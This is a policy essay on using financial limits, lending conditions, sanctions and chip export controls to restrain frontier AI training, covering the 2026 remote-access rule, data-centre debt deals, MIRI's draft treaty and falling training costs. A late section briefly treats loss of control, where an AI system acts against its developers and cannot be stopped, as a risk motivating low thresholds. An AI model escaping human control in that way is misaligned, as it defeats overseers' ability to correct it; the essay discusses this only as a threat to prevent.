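BIS restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

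A cluster of 760 chips is far below frontier scale. Running at 40% of full speed, it would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. But it could match the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months, so the rule also covers projects that are below the frontier but still important.

The rule requires a kind of know-your-customer check. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers must be able to show how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. A data centre that later starts serving a restricted customer also needs permission, even for chips it already has. BIS can therefore control chips after the original seller can no longer track them.

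Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS considers diversion from there more likely. American-owned recipients are exempt, though exporters must report those shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with different exceptions.

The rule has two apparent weaknesses. It counts the computing power at one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. Chips spread out this way would be poorly suited to one large training run but adequate for many smaller ones. BIS's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend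 its powers. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements.

### Ball's case against compute controls

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the American policy researcher Dean Ball accepts that the export controls had worked reasonably well and seemed to have held back Chinese AI, but he argues that they tend to expand. Smuggling and foreign rentals undermined narrow restrictions on China, so within about two years the United States was trying to regulate large data centres worldwide. He also thinks BIS has too little money and outdated computer systems for the job.

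The events of 2026 partly support him. The government abolished the worldwide licensing system, but then restricted foreign data centres' customers and added licence requirements for more countries. Financial sanctions expanded in a similar way after 2001.

Ball's second objection is that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, and that they will stop working once it does. He calls this outcome inevitable. Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s suggests that it wants to become independent of American chips, but not that it will succeed. A control that works for ten years may be worth having even if it eventually fails.

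He also argues that even supporters of export controls no longer expect them to stop China from training frontier models. They hope instead to limit how widely China can use AI, since serving millions of customers takes many chips. If he is right, the controls are weakest at restricting training, which would also be the purpose of a financial limit.

Ball considers compute governance unsuitable for rules inside the United States, because denying chips to the domestic economy would make no sense. He worries most about mechanisms built into chips to monitor their use, which could give hackers a way in or let the government watch all AI computing. These objections are strong against on-chip surveillance but weaker against counting chip-hours, which providers do anyway. Sastry and colleagues share some of his concerns and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

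### How payment records help to trace chips

Chip smugglers can falsify shipping papers, but they still have to pay for the chips, and those payments can reveal foreign funding that the papers hide. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods, but investigators found more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, which connected the purchases to foreign money.

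In November 2023 FinCEN and BIS asked banks to mark suspicious-activity reports about export-control evasion with a special code, so that investigators could find them. In October 2024 BIS published further guidance, which recommends that financial institutions check customers against export-control lists and watch for signs of evasion, such as a buyer who will not identify the end user or a last-minute change that sends a payment through a different country. BIS also reminded banks that they can break the law themselves by financing a transaction they know violates the export rules.

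This guidance covers exports in general. BIS issued warnings specific to AI chips in May 2025, but addressed them to the industry. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that one warning sign was a foreign data centre training models for a China-based company. A bank would struggle to notice this from payments alone, because a monthly cloud bill looks much the same whatever the customer is training.

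Lenders may be better placed than payment banks, and the November 2026 rule gives them a financial reason to ask about a tenant's customers, which they previously had little interest in doing. A data centre that breaks the rule could lose its supply of chips, and with it the rent that repays the loan. The law firm Katten advises lenders to investigate export-control risks before they lend and to write loan terms that treat a violation as a default, but lenders have no duty to follow this advice.

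Export controls have also borrowed from financial sanctions. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities, matching the Treasury's test for frozen assets. BIS suspended the change that November after trade negotiations with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Before the change, a listed company could often avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary, and the suspension allowed this again.

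### Which tasks suit financial controls

Financial controls are better at identifying the people behind a purchase, because a payment can link a front company to its real backer when the delivery address cannot. They can also punish a foreign distributor that is out of reach of American police but still needs dollars.

Loan contracts can give early warning as well. A regulator who could read a contract like the one for Anthropic's chips would learn the tenant, the owner and the planned capacity before most of the equipment was running. Chip orders also give early warning of a project's size, but they may name only a distributor.

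Financial controls are much worse than controls on chips at stopping training on chips that a developer already has. A developer with as much cash as Anthropic could continue without a loan, whereas a data centre could disconnect the chips at once. Financial controls are also a poor way to limit the size of a training run, because a lender would have to guess the number of operations from the price, while a computing provider can estimate it from chip-hours.

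Financial controls add nothing when a company such as Google trains on its own chips with its own income, because there is no loan to refuse, but inspectors could still count the chips. Neither financial controls nor chip controls help much after an open-weight model is released, because a copy can run on far less hardware than training required, and its users may need no outside funding.

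## How a financial limit on frontier AI training would work

A financial limit on frontier AI training would ban funding for training above a set size, or allow it only on certain conditions. It could delay a laboratory that has to borrow for a new data centre, but it would affect a company that pays from its own income much less. Enforcing the limit would require knowing how developers use their chips.

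The American outbound investment programme is the closest existing example. It has all the parts such a limit needs: a trigger based partly on training compute, investors who must check the facts and comply, and the Treasury as a supervisor that can penalise them. A limit on training inside the United States would need the same parts, but they would be harder to design because the sums are larger and the funders more varied.

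### What would trigger the limit

A dollar limit would be the easiest for a lender to apply, but a poor guide to the size of a training run. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If the rent fell to $1, the same money would pay for a run twice as large.

A limit measured in training compute is closer to what the government wants to restrict. But a lender can't apply it when signing a loan, because nobody knows exactly what the chips will be used for over the next five years.

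A lender knows how many chips it is paying for. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, so a law could require lenders to report any loan for a cluster of that size. Banning such loans would be much cruder, because the borrower might use the cluster only to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model.

The most workable design probably uses both the number of chips and training compute. Lenders would have to report loans for more than a set number of chips, and borrowers would need permission for training runs above a set amount of compute. A loan for 100,000 chips could then go ahead, on condition that nobody uses them for a run above 10²⁶ operations without permission.

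### Who would have to obey it

The limit would have to apply to banks, private credit funds, shareholders, and suppliers that guarantee loans or leases. A rule that covered only payments would miss these guarantees, because the supplier pays nothing unless the borrower or tenant defaults. Such guarantees have grown quickly. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reports that Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, compared with $6.5 billion the previous September.

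Large purchases of computing can also fund the seller's AI training. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing capacity from October 2026 to June 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic*. That comes to about $30 billion. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI and could spend the income on training or borrow against it. A law that covered only loans and shares would not restrict these payments.

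Lenders already have some power to set conditions. In July 2026, banks led by Morgan Stanley were discussing a loan for a data centre in Texas that Anthropic would use. CNA's *Banks in talks to lend $15 billion for Anthropic data center* reports that Google limited its guarantee to the minimum the lenders required. Lenders could also require a limit on training, but they would need a reason to do it.

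### Proof, supervision and penalties

A lender can't see what a tenant computes, so proof of compliance has to come from the data-centre operator, which can measure chip-hours. The lenders for Anthropic's first large chip deal release their money in about 16 stages of roughly $2.2 billion each. Before each stage, a supervisor could require the operator to certify how much computing the largest training run had used. The lenders would have less influence after releasing the last of the money, although the contract could still treat a violation as a default.

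Someone independent would have to check the certificates. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses bank supervision as a model for overseeing AI laboratories. A bank supervisor is funded by the state or a levy, so a bank can't cut off its funding after a disagreement. The supervisor can start with a question, move on to an order, and finally freeze a product or withdraw a licence.

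These powers are useful only if the supervisor is willing to use them. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, the Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years. FINMA never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

Penalties would have to match the size of the deals. The Treasury's first penalty under the outbound rules was $200,000. The lenders on one $24 billion part of Anthropic's debt will earn $1.38 billion a year in interest once they have lent the full amount, so they could ignore a fine of that size. American emergency-powers law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, which no lender could ignore. The developer should face a penalty too, because it knows much better than the lender whether it has broken the limit.

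### What existing American law allows

The best survey of existing powers is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. It concludes that the US government could not track and license frontier AI without a new law, although several existing laws could authorise part of this. The memo is mainly about AI developers, so some of the uses against funders in this table are extrapolations.

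| Power | Possible use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Make lenders and developers report planned data centres and training runs | Only collects information |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Let companies agree on limits without breaking competition law | Companies can refuse to join |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block foreign investment in an American laboratory | Needs a foreign party and a threat that comes largely from abroad |
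| Conditions on federal contracts | Forbid contractors to exceed a training limit or to deal with companies that do | Does not bind companies outside the federal supply chain |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Demand confidential information about investments | Cannot restrict them |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main basis for American financial sanctions, is poorly suited to restricting domestic lending. It might let a president block an investment by Abu Dhabi in OpenAI if he could show a foreign threat, but it would not cover a loan from an American fund to an American company for a data centre in Texas.

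If ten banks agreed not to finance training above a certain size, someone could sue them for restricting competition. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could protect them, because it covers agreements that companies make with the president's approval. Bullock and colleagues suggest that laboratories could use it to agree on a pause or on how fast training runs may grow. The law also mentions representatives of "financing", so lenders could probably join such an agreement.

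Contract conditions could have the widest effect. Courts usually let a president attach conditions to federal contracts if the conditions are reasonably related to efficient purchasing. Bullock and colleagues think the government could even forbid contractors to deal with companies that break the conditions, although this would be a new and aggressive use of presidential power. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell to the government, so the conditions could apply to some of the richest backers of other developers.

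Some of these powers have become less useful since 2024. President Biden's administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest models, but President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. The Act was due to expire that September, so using it now depends on Congress renewing it. The COINS Act of December 2025 did not restrict lending to American laboratories.

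States that tried to impose such a limit would also face federal resistance. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* describes a December 2025 order requiring the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. A New York law against lending for large training runs would be an obvious target. The order also uses a financial control to discourage AI regulation, by requiring the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funding to states whose AI laws the department considers onerous.

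### A laboratory that borrows

Lenders can have a lot of influence over an AI company's plans. In November 2025, Anthropic's $50 billion infrastructure plan was more than five times its annualised revenue, which was less than $9 billion. A law that stopped lenders from financing the plan would probably have delayed most of it, although Anthropic could still have rented some capacity from Amazon or Google.

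A ban on backstops alone would have been much weaker. At Epoch AI's upper bound, losing Broadcom's backstop would have raised the interest rate on the $24 billion part of the debt by 2.75 percentage points, adding $660 million a year. That was about 7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in November 2025, a serious expense but not enough to end the project.

This calculation assumes that lenders would still have supplied the money, which the first deal left unclear. The $63 billion deal of October 2026 suggests that they were willing to lend a larger share without a guarantee. Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal*, which relays a Financial Times report that put the total at $60 billion, says that Broadcom would guarantee about $42 billion. The other $18 billion was junior debt backed by Anthropic's lease payments, so the share without a guarantee rose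 from 13% in the first deal to 30%.

Blackstone was to supply half of the junior debt at an interest rate of 10%, plus fees and discounts. Four months earlier, Anthropic had paid 8.5% on similar debt. Investors were therefore willing to take more risk on Anthropic itself, but they wanted a higher return.

If the government banned every backstop, the extra cost of borrowing could exceed 2.75 percentage points. Many developers would then compete for the few lenders willing to take the risk alone. The weakest developers might find no lender at any interest rate, in which case the ban would stop their projects rather than just make borrowing more expensive.

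### A laboratory that pays from revenue

By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, so the $50 billion plan equalled about one year's sales. The extra $660 million a year would have been about 1.4% of revenue. A limit on lenders that might have blocked the plan in November would have threatened it much less six months later.

However, Anthropic needed most of its revenue for running costs. Its first operating profit was close to $1 billion, for the three months to June. Its first deals needed about $45 billion of debt for each gigawatt of chips and buildings, so a year of profits at that rate, about $4 billion, would pay for less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

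Anthropic's commitments also grew. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that the company signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. That is about eleven times its annualised revenue in May, although the payments are spread over many years. Anthropic had become less dependent on lenders for its old plan, but it had to borrow again for its new ones.

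A company with $47 billion in annual revenue, though, could cover a $1 billion training run with eight days of revenue. A limit on lenders could slow the growth of such a company's computing capacity, but the law would have to bind the company itself to restrict what it does with the chips it already has.

### A technology company with other businesses

Google can pay for training from its advertising income, and its bondholders lend to the whole company, not to a particular project.

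A law could require a company that sells bonds to promise not to spend the money on large training runs, but the company could easily get around this. Suppose Google has $100 billion from advertising and borrows another $50 billion. It could spend the borrowed money on offices and ordinary cloud computing, which would leave more of the advertising money for training. Only a rule covering all of Google's spending would prevent this, and such a rule would regulate training directly instead of regulating its funders.

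A limit on backstops would still affect Google's support for other developers. But if Google could no longer guarantee Anthropic's rent, it might use more of its money and chips to train its own models. The limit would then weaken a competitor of Google's without reducing total training.

### A state

A government can exempt its own projects from its own rules. In a democracy, the strongest financial check on a state project is the legislature, which can refuse to fund it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures attach conditions to military AI funding, such as naming the person who can stop a system. This would work only if the legislature knew about the project and was willing to confront the government.

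Foreign sanctions would mainly affect what the state has to buy abroad, as they do with nuclear programmes. For AI training, the most important purchase is chips.

### Sanctions in MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for using sanctions against AI training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause a catastrophe if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prevent anyone from building it until they could do so safely.

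The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Countries would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. A financial limit could not enforce such low thresholds. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million, which a rich individual could pay without borrowing.

The draft therefore relies on chip controls and uses financial measures to support them. Article VIII forbids member countries to fund banned research, such as work on training powerful models with far less computing power. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting the publication and funding of domestic research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. The American pause on pathogen research worked in much the same way.

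Under Article XI, a member that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. If the agreement's Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the forceful measures in Article XII.

Article XII applies to non-members as well as members. It lets countries use cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes to prevent someone from building superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they must first try other measures, including economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

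Sanctions would be too slow to stop a single training run. Sanctions on Iran took years to produce a deal, whereas a cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three days. The run could be over before the accused country had to explain itself. Sanctions would be more useful against something slow and visible, such as a country building a large data centre and refusing inspections.

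The Council would also find it hard to punish its most powerful members. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the Council would act by unanimous consensus and at first consist of the United States and China. Either country could presumably block sanctions against itself, much as Russia blocked the renewal of the UN panel on North Korea.

Against smaller countries, the coalition could be stronger than the one that sanctioned North Korea, because the target would have no large economy to turn to if the United States and China both enforced the rules. This matches the evidence that sanctions threats work best on governments that depend on the countries making them.

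### Investors as a check

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a milder form of financial pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to state publicly who inside the company can stop a dangerous project, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI systems build new ones faster than anyone can check them. Pension funds and other large investors would ask these questions of companies they own shares in, publish which ones had answered, and vote accordingly. Later, funds, insurers and cloud providers would make outside supervision a condition of doing business with a laboratory.

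This plan would not require anyone to slow down at first. Its main advantage is that investors could begin without a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues also think trustees would have a legal reason to act, because they could not later claim ignorance of a publicly identified risk. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may benefit if the idea spreads.

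The paper itself gives a reason to doubt that investors would be a strong check. It says the capital behind Anthropic "bets on speed", and that this pressure prevents companies from slowing down. Investors who expect to profit from faster development are unlikely to threaten to withdraw their money to slow it down.

Anthropic's share sale in late 2026 supports this doubt. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked the company to pause the sale until it had fully addressed the safety concerns that it had raised itself. Levine oversees public pension funds with more than $325 billion, and he warned that a catastrophic accident after the sale would be terrible for the share price. Anthropic began talking to him but went ahead with the sale in November, and investors ordered far more shares than it was selling.

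Levine also pointed out that some of the city's money is in funds that track a stock-market index. These funds have to buy a company's shares once it joins the index, whatever their managers think of it. The managers can still vote and ask questions, but they can't easily refuse the investment.

### Moving abroad

A laboratory that could not get money in the United States might move its training to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract would not stop a company determined to leave. Developers in other countries could also catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would do so in about six months.

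Moving a large data centre's work would take time, because the laboratory would need chips, buildings and electricity elsewhere. The planned Texas campus, for example, includes its own 1.6-gigawatt gas power plant. American law could also apply to American investors' funding abroad, as the outbound investment rules do.

Export controls could keep chips from reaching a laboratory that moved abroad, but the current ones would not, because the rule of November 2026 exempts American-owned recipients in several Asian countries from the new licence requirement. A financial limit could therefore probably delay a move by a few years, but to do more it would need matching rules on chips and, eventually, the cooperation of other governments.

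### Lost benefits and harm to lawful companies

A limit could also prevent useful work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would mean losing some benefits of more capable AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. It would let people keep using existing models and encourage specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

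Refusing a loan is less precise, because if the data centre is never built, it can't run those systems either. Attaching a training limit to the loan would avoid much of this loss, as long as the operator could check that the tenant obeyed it.

Companies that had followed every rule could also suffer. If the government had ordered lenders to stop funding the Lake Mariner project halfway through, its developer, TeraWulf, might have ended up with unfinished buildings and a large debt. A fairer law would apply only to new loans, but hundreds of billions of dollars in existing commitments could still pay for more capacity.

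Banks might also refuse to deal with small AI companies because checking them costs more than the business is worth. Some banks have refused charities for this reason under terrorist financing rules. A high threshold would reduce this problem, but MIRI's limit of 16 chips is too low to do so, since a well-funded university laboratory may have a cluster of about that size.

### An advantage for the richest companies

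A limit on outside funding would hurt new companies more than Google or Meta, which can pay for much of their training themselves. The cost of supervision would add to the larger companies' advantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest lighter rules for less capable developers and shared supervisory services, but they accept that these measures would only reduce it.

A better answer is to apply the same limit on training compute to every company, however it is funded. A rich company could still build data centres more cheaply than its competitors, but could not train a larger model than the law allowed. The financial rules would help enforce this limit on companies that borrow, and inspectors would have to enforce it on the rest. Without a general limit, I think a ban on outside funding would probably do more to concentrate the industry than to restrict it.

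### Political support up to December 2026

The American government has little reason to cut off the AI industry's funding, because it wants the industry to grow. A December 2025 executive order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI with as few rules as possible.

Several industry leaders nevertheless called for slower development in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI agreed to raise or spend less money.

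On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

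The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, which makes the audits less independent than Rosenbacke and colleagues want.

The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump also created a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its report should appear around the start of February 2027.

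On 3 December the companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. None of the published commitments limits the size of a training run or the money companies may raise for it.

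A financial limit therefore has little chance under current American policy. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI replies that support for a policy can appear suddenly, for example after an alarming accident.

Once the companies have hired their auditors, a bank could ask for the auditor's report before paying out each instalment of a data-centre loan, and withhold the money if the auditor found serious failures. This would not require a new law. The lenders that turned down data-centre deals in 2026 were worried about repayment, so they would probably ask for such reports only if they saw an AI accident as a threat to repayment.

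## How falling training costs weaken financial controls

A financial limit can stop a developer from training a model only while the training costs more than the developer can easily find. The cost of matching an existing model falls every year, so a limit that stops all but the richest companies now may stop very few people in five years. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

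A lower training cost increases the actor's surplus in the feasibility condition. Suppose a group has $5 million and wants to train a model that costs $1 billion. It can't afford the model, even without financial controls. If the cost falls to $1 million, controls have to take more than 80% of the group's money to stop it. At $100,000, they have to take more than 98%.

### Why the cost falls

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 per year. Chips also do more work per dollar each year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this improves by a factor of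 about 1.3 annually.

A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's abilities with only about 3% of its training compute. Someone still had to pay to train the original, so distillation helps companies that are catching up more than the company in front, which has no better model to learn from. Cutting off a follower's investors may not prevent distillation, because collecting a model's answers can cost far less than training the model.

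### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms and data by how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The best-known estimate, a factor of 3, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. This estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers have since gained a lot from later training that teaches models to reason through a problem before answering.

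Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a factor of about 6. They used scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability and F is its training compute, while k measures how much capability rises with compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

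The result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve models in three families. Two of the families imply a factor of 4 or 5, but the third implies 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. They also left out distilled models, so their estimate omits some of what helps followers.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catching up more directly. For each of a series of scores on an index that averages ten tests, it calculates how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights the author chose was about 60-fold.

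The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000, so a few unusual models could distort the average. One critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models were doing this, because they had used a lot of compute for their ability. When the author removed them, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this, but pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained specifically for the tests. Asked for a forecast, the critic predicted a factor of about 13 over the following year, fairly close to MIRI's overall judgement of 20. MIRI gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

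Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10, including the later stages of training, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. Ten seems a reasonable working figure for a company that is catching up, but a government that relied on it could easily misjudge by several years how long a control would last.

### From $1 billion to $1 million

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years until a $1 billion run costs $1 million is

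ln(1,000) / ln(*g*)

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Years until the run costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3 | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.7 |

This calculation holds capability fixed and ignores hardware prices. If the amount of computation a dollar buys also grew 1.3-fold each year, the longest time would fall from 6.3 to 5.1 years, and the shortest from 1.7 to 1.6. The calculation also assumes that progress continues at the same rate, which is most doubtful for MIRI's figures because they come from less than three years of data.

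A cheap training run can be part of an expensive project, as it was at DeepSeek, so financial controls might affect followers for somewhat longer than the table suggests.

Falling compute requirements also undermine legal thresholds. If the requirements fall by a factor of 6 each year, training a model that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 460 three years later, for a run of the same length. Those 460 chips would cost about $14 million at $30,000 each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments must monitor more and more computing, or monitor a large amount from the start. A rule for lenders would likewise have to cover much smaller loans, and many buyers of 460 chips would not need a loan.

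### The rising cost of the frontier

The newest capabilities are becoming more expensive while older ones become cheaper. The earlier estimates of $40 million for GPT-4's final run in 2023 and $1 billion for the largest runs by 2027 imply that the cost of the largest run grows about 2.2-fold each year. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $11 billion three years after the first $1 billion run. By then, if Epoch AI's best guess is right, a follower could match the $1 billion model for about $1 million. A limit on outside funding might still delay the $11 billion run but would hardly affect the follower.

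Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given capability the "access effect" and the improvement in what a developer can train with a fixed budget the "performance effect". Large developers benefit from the same advances as small ones, so they can stay ahead even as their old models become easy to match.

The performance effect also means that a spending limit would not stop the leading models from improving. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of these models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units if training compute had stayed the same. A limit that kept compute constant might therefore slow progress to a little over half its usual pace, though this estimate is rough because their range for the contribution of algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 units.

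A limit on the largest runs might slow progress more than this, because some new methods work much better in large runs. In an experiment cited by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress comes from using such methods in ever larger runs, smaller runs would gain less from them. However, the experiment used tiny models, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

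MIRI's factors of 16 and 60 describe how quickly developers match a model that someone has already trained. If a limit stopped everyone from reaching a new capability, followers would have no model with that capability to distil and no published details to learn from. The lower estimates are therefore a better guide to how long a limit on the whole industry would last, while the higher estimates are a better guide if some large developers escape the limit.

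### Whether the danger comes from a capability or from being first

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI can watch the largest developers. If it wants to stop terrorists from using AI to make a virus, it has to control every model good enough to help them, however far behind the frontier.

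Toner compares falling training costs to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear weapons have not become easier to make in this way, but AI training has become cheaper, so a control on its funding could work at first and then become both intrusive and ineffective.

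A better model might protect people from the misuse of older ones. A company with the best model could find and fix software flaws before criminals with a weaker model exploit them. Pilz and colleagues think this could work for cybersecurity, but warn that biology may favour the attacker. Even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design. The danger from biological weapons therefore probably depends on whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability, and having a better model gives limited protection.

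Being first matters more in military competition, where a small advantage can be decisive. It may also matter for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. Toner says her argument does not apply to that risk, because people have little experience with machines more capable than themselves.

But loss of control may also depend on a fixed level of capability. If a system at that level can escape human control, the first company to build one creates the danger, and so does anyone who later builds one more cheaply. Delaying the first company would gain time but would not make later systems safe. This helps explain why MIRI's draft agreement sets such low thresholds and restricts research into cheaper training.

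### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also try to make a large training run less visible by splitting it across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to do this. A large company can link its own data centres, as several frontier developers already have, or many independent participants can combine their chips over the internet.

Training a model across linked data centres does little to weaken financial controls because one company still pays for all of them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explores a 10-gigawatt training run powered by 23 existing gas power plants, with a new data centre near each plant and 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable connecting the sites. At the $45 billion of debt per gigawatt in Anthropic's first deals, the project would need about $450 billion of debt, or nearly $20 billion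 per site, which no lender would overlook. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a concern that governments could lose track of who owns which chips if companies gave up giant data centres, but loan contracts would still help to show who owns the sites.

Training runs over the internet are much smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* lists the largest such models from three companies: Pluralis Research's 8-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience. Each had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the gap may be different at the end of 2026.

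A $1 billion run and a $1 million run also differ by a factor of a thousand, so the years in the table apply here too. If compute requirements fall by a factor of 6 each year, a network with a thousandth of the frontier's compute could match today's frontier models in about four years without growing. It could therefore weaken a control on a fixed capability even if it never caught up with the frontier.

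So far, investors have paid for much of this work. The crypto investment firm Paradigm led a $50 million round for Nous Research in April 2025, and the venture firm Founders Fund led a $15 million round for Prime Intellect the same year. A government could still pressure companies like these through their investors.

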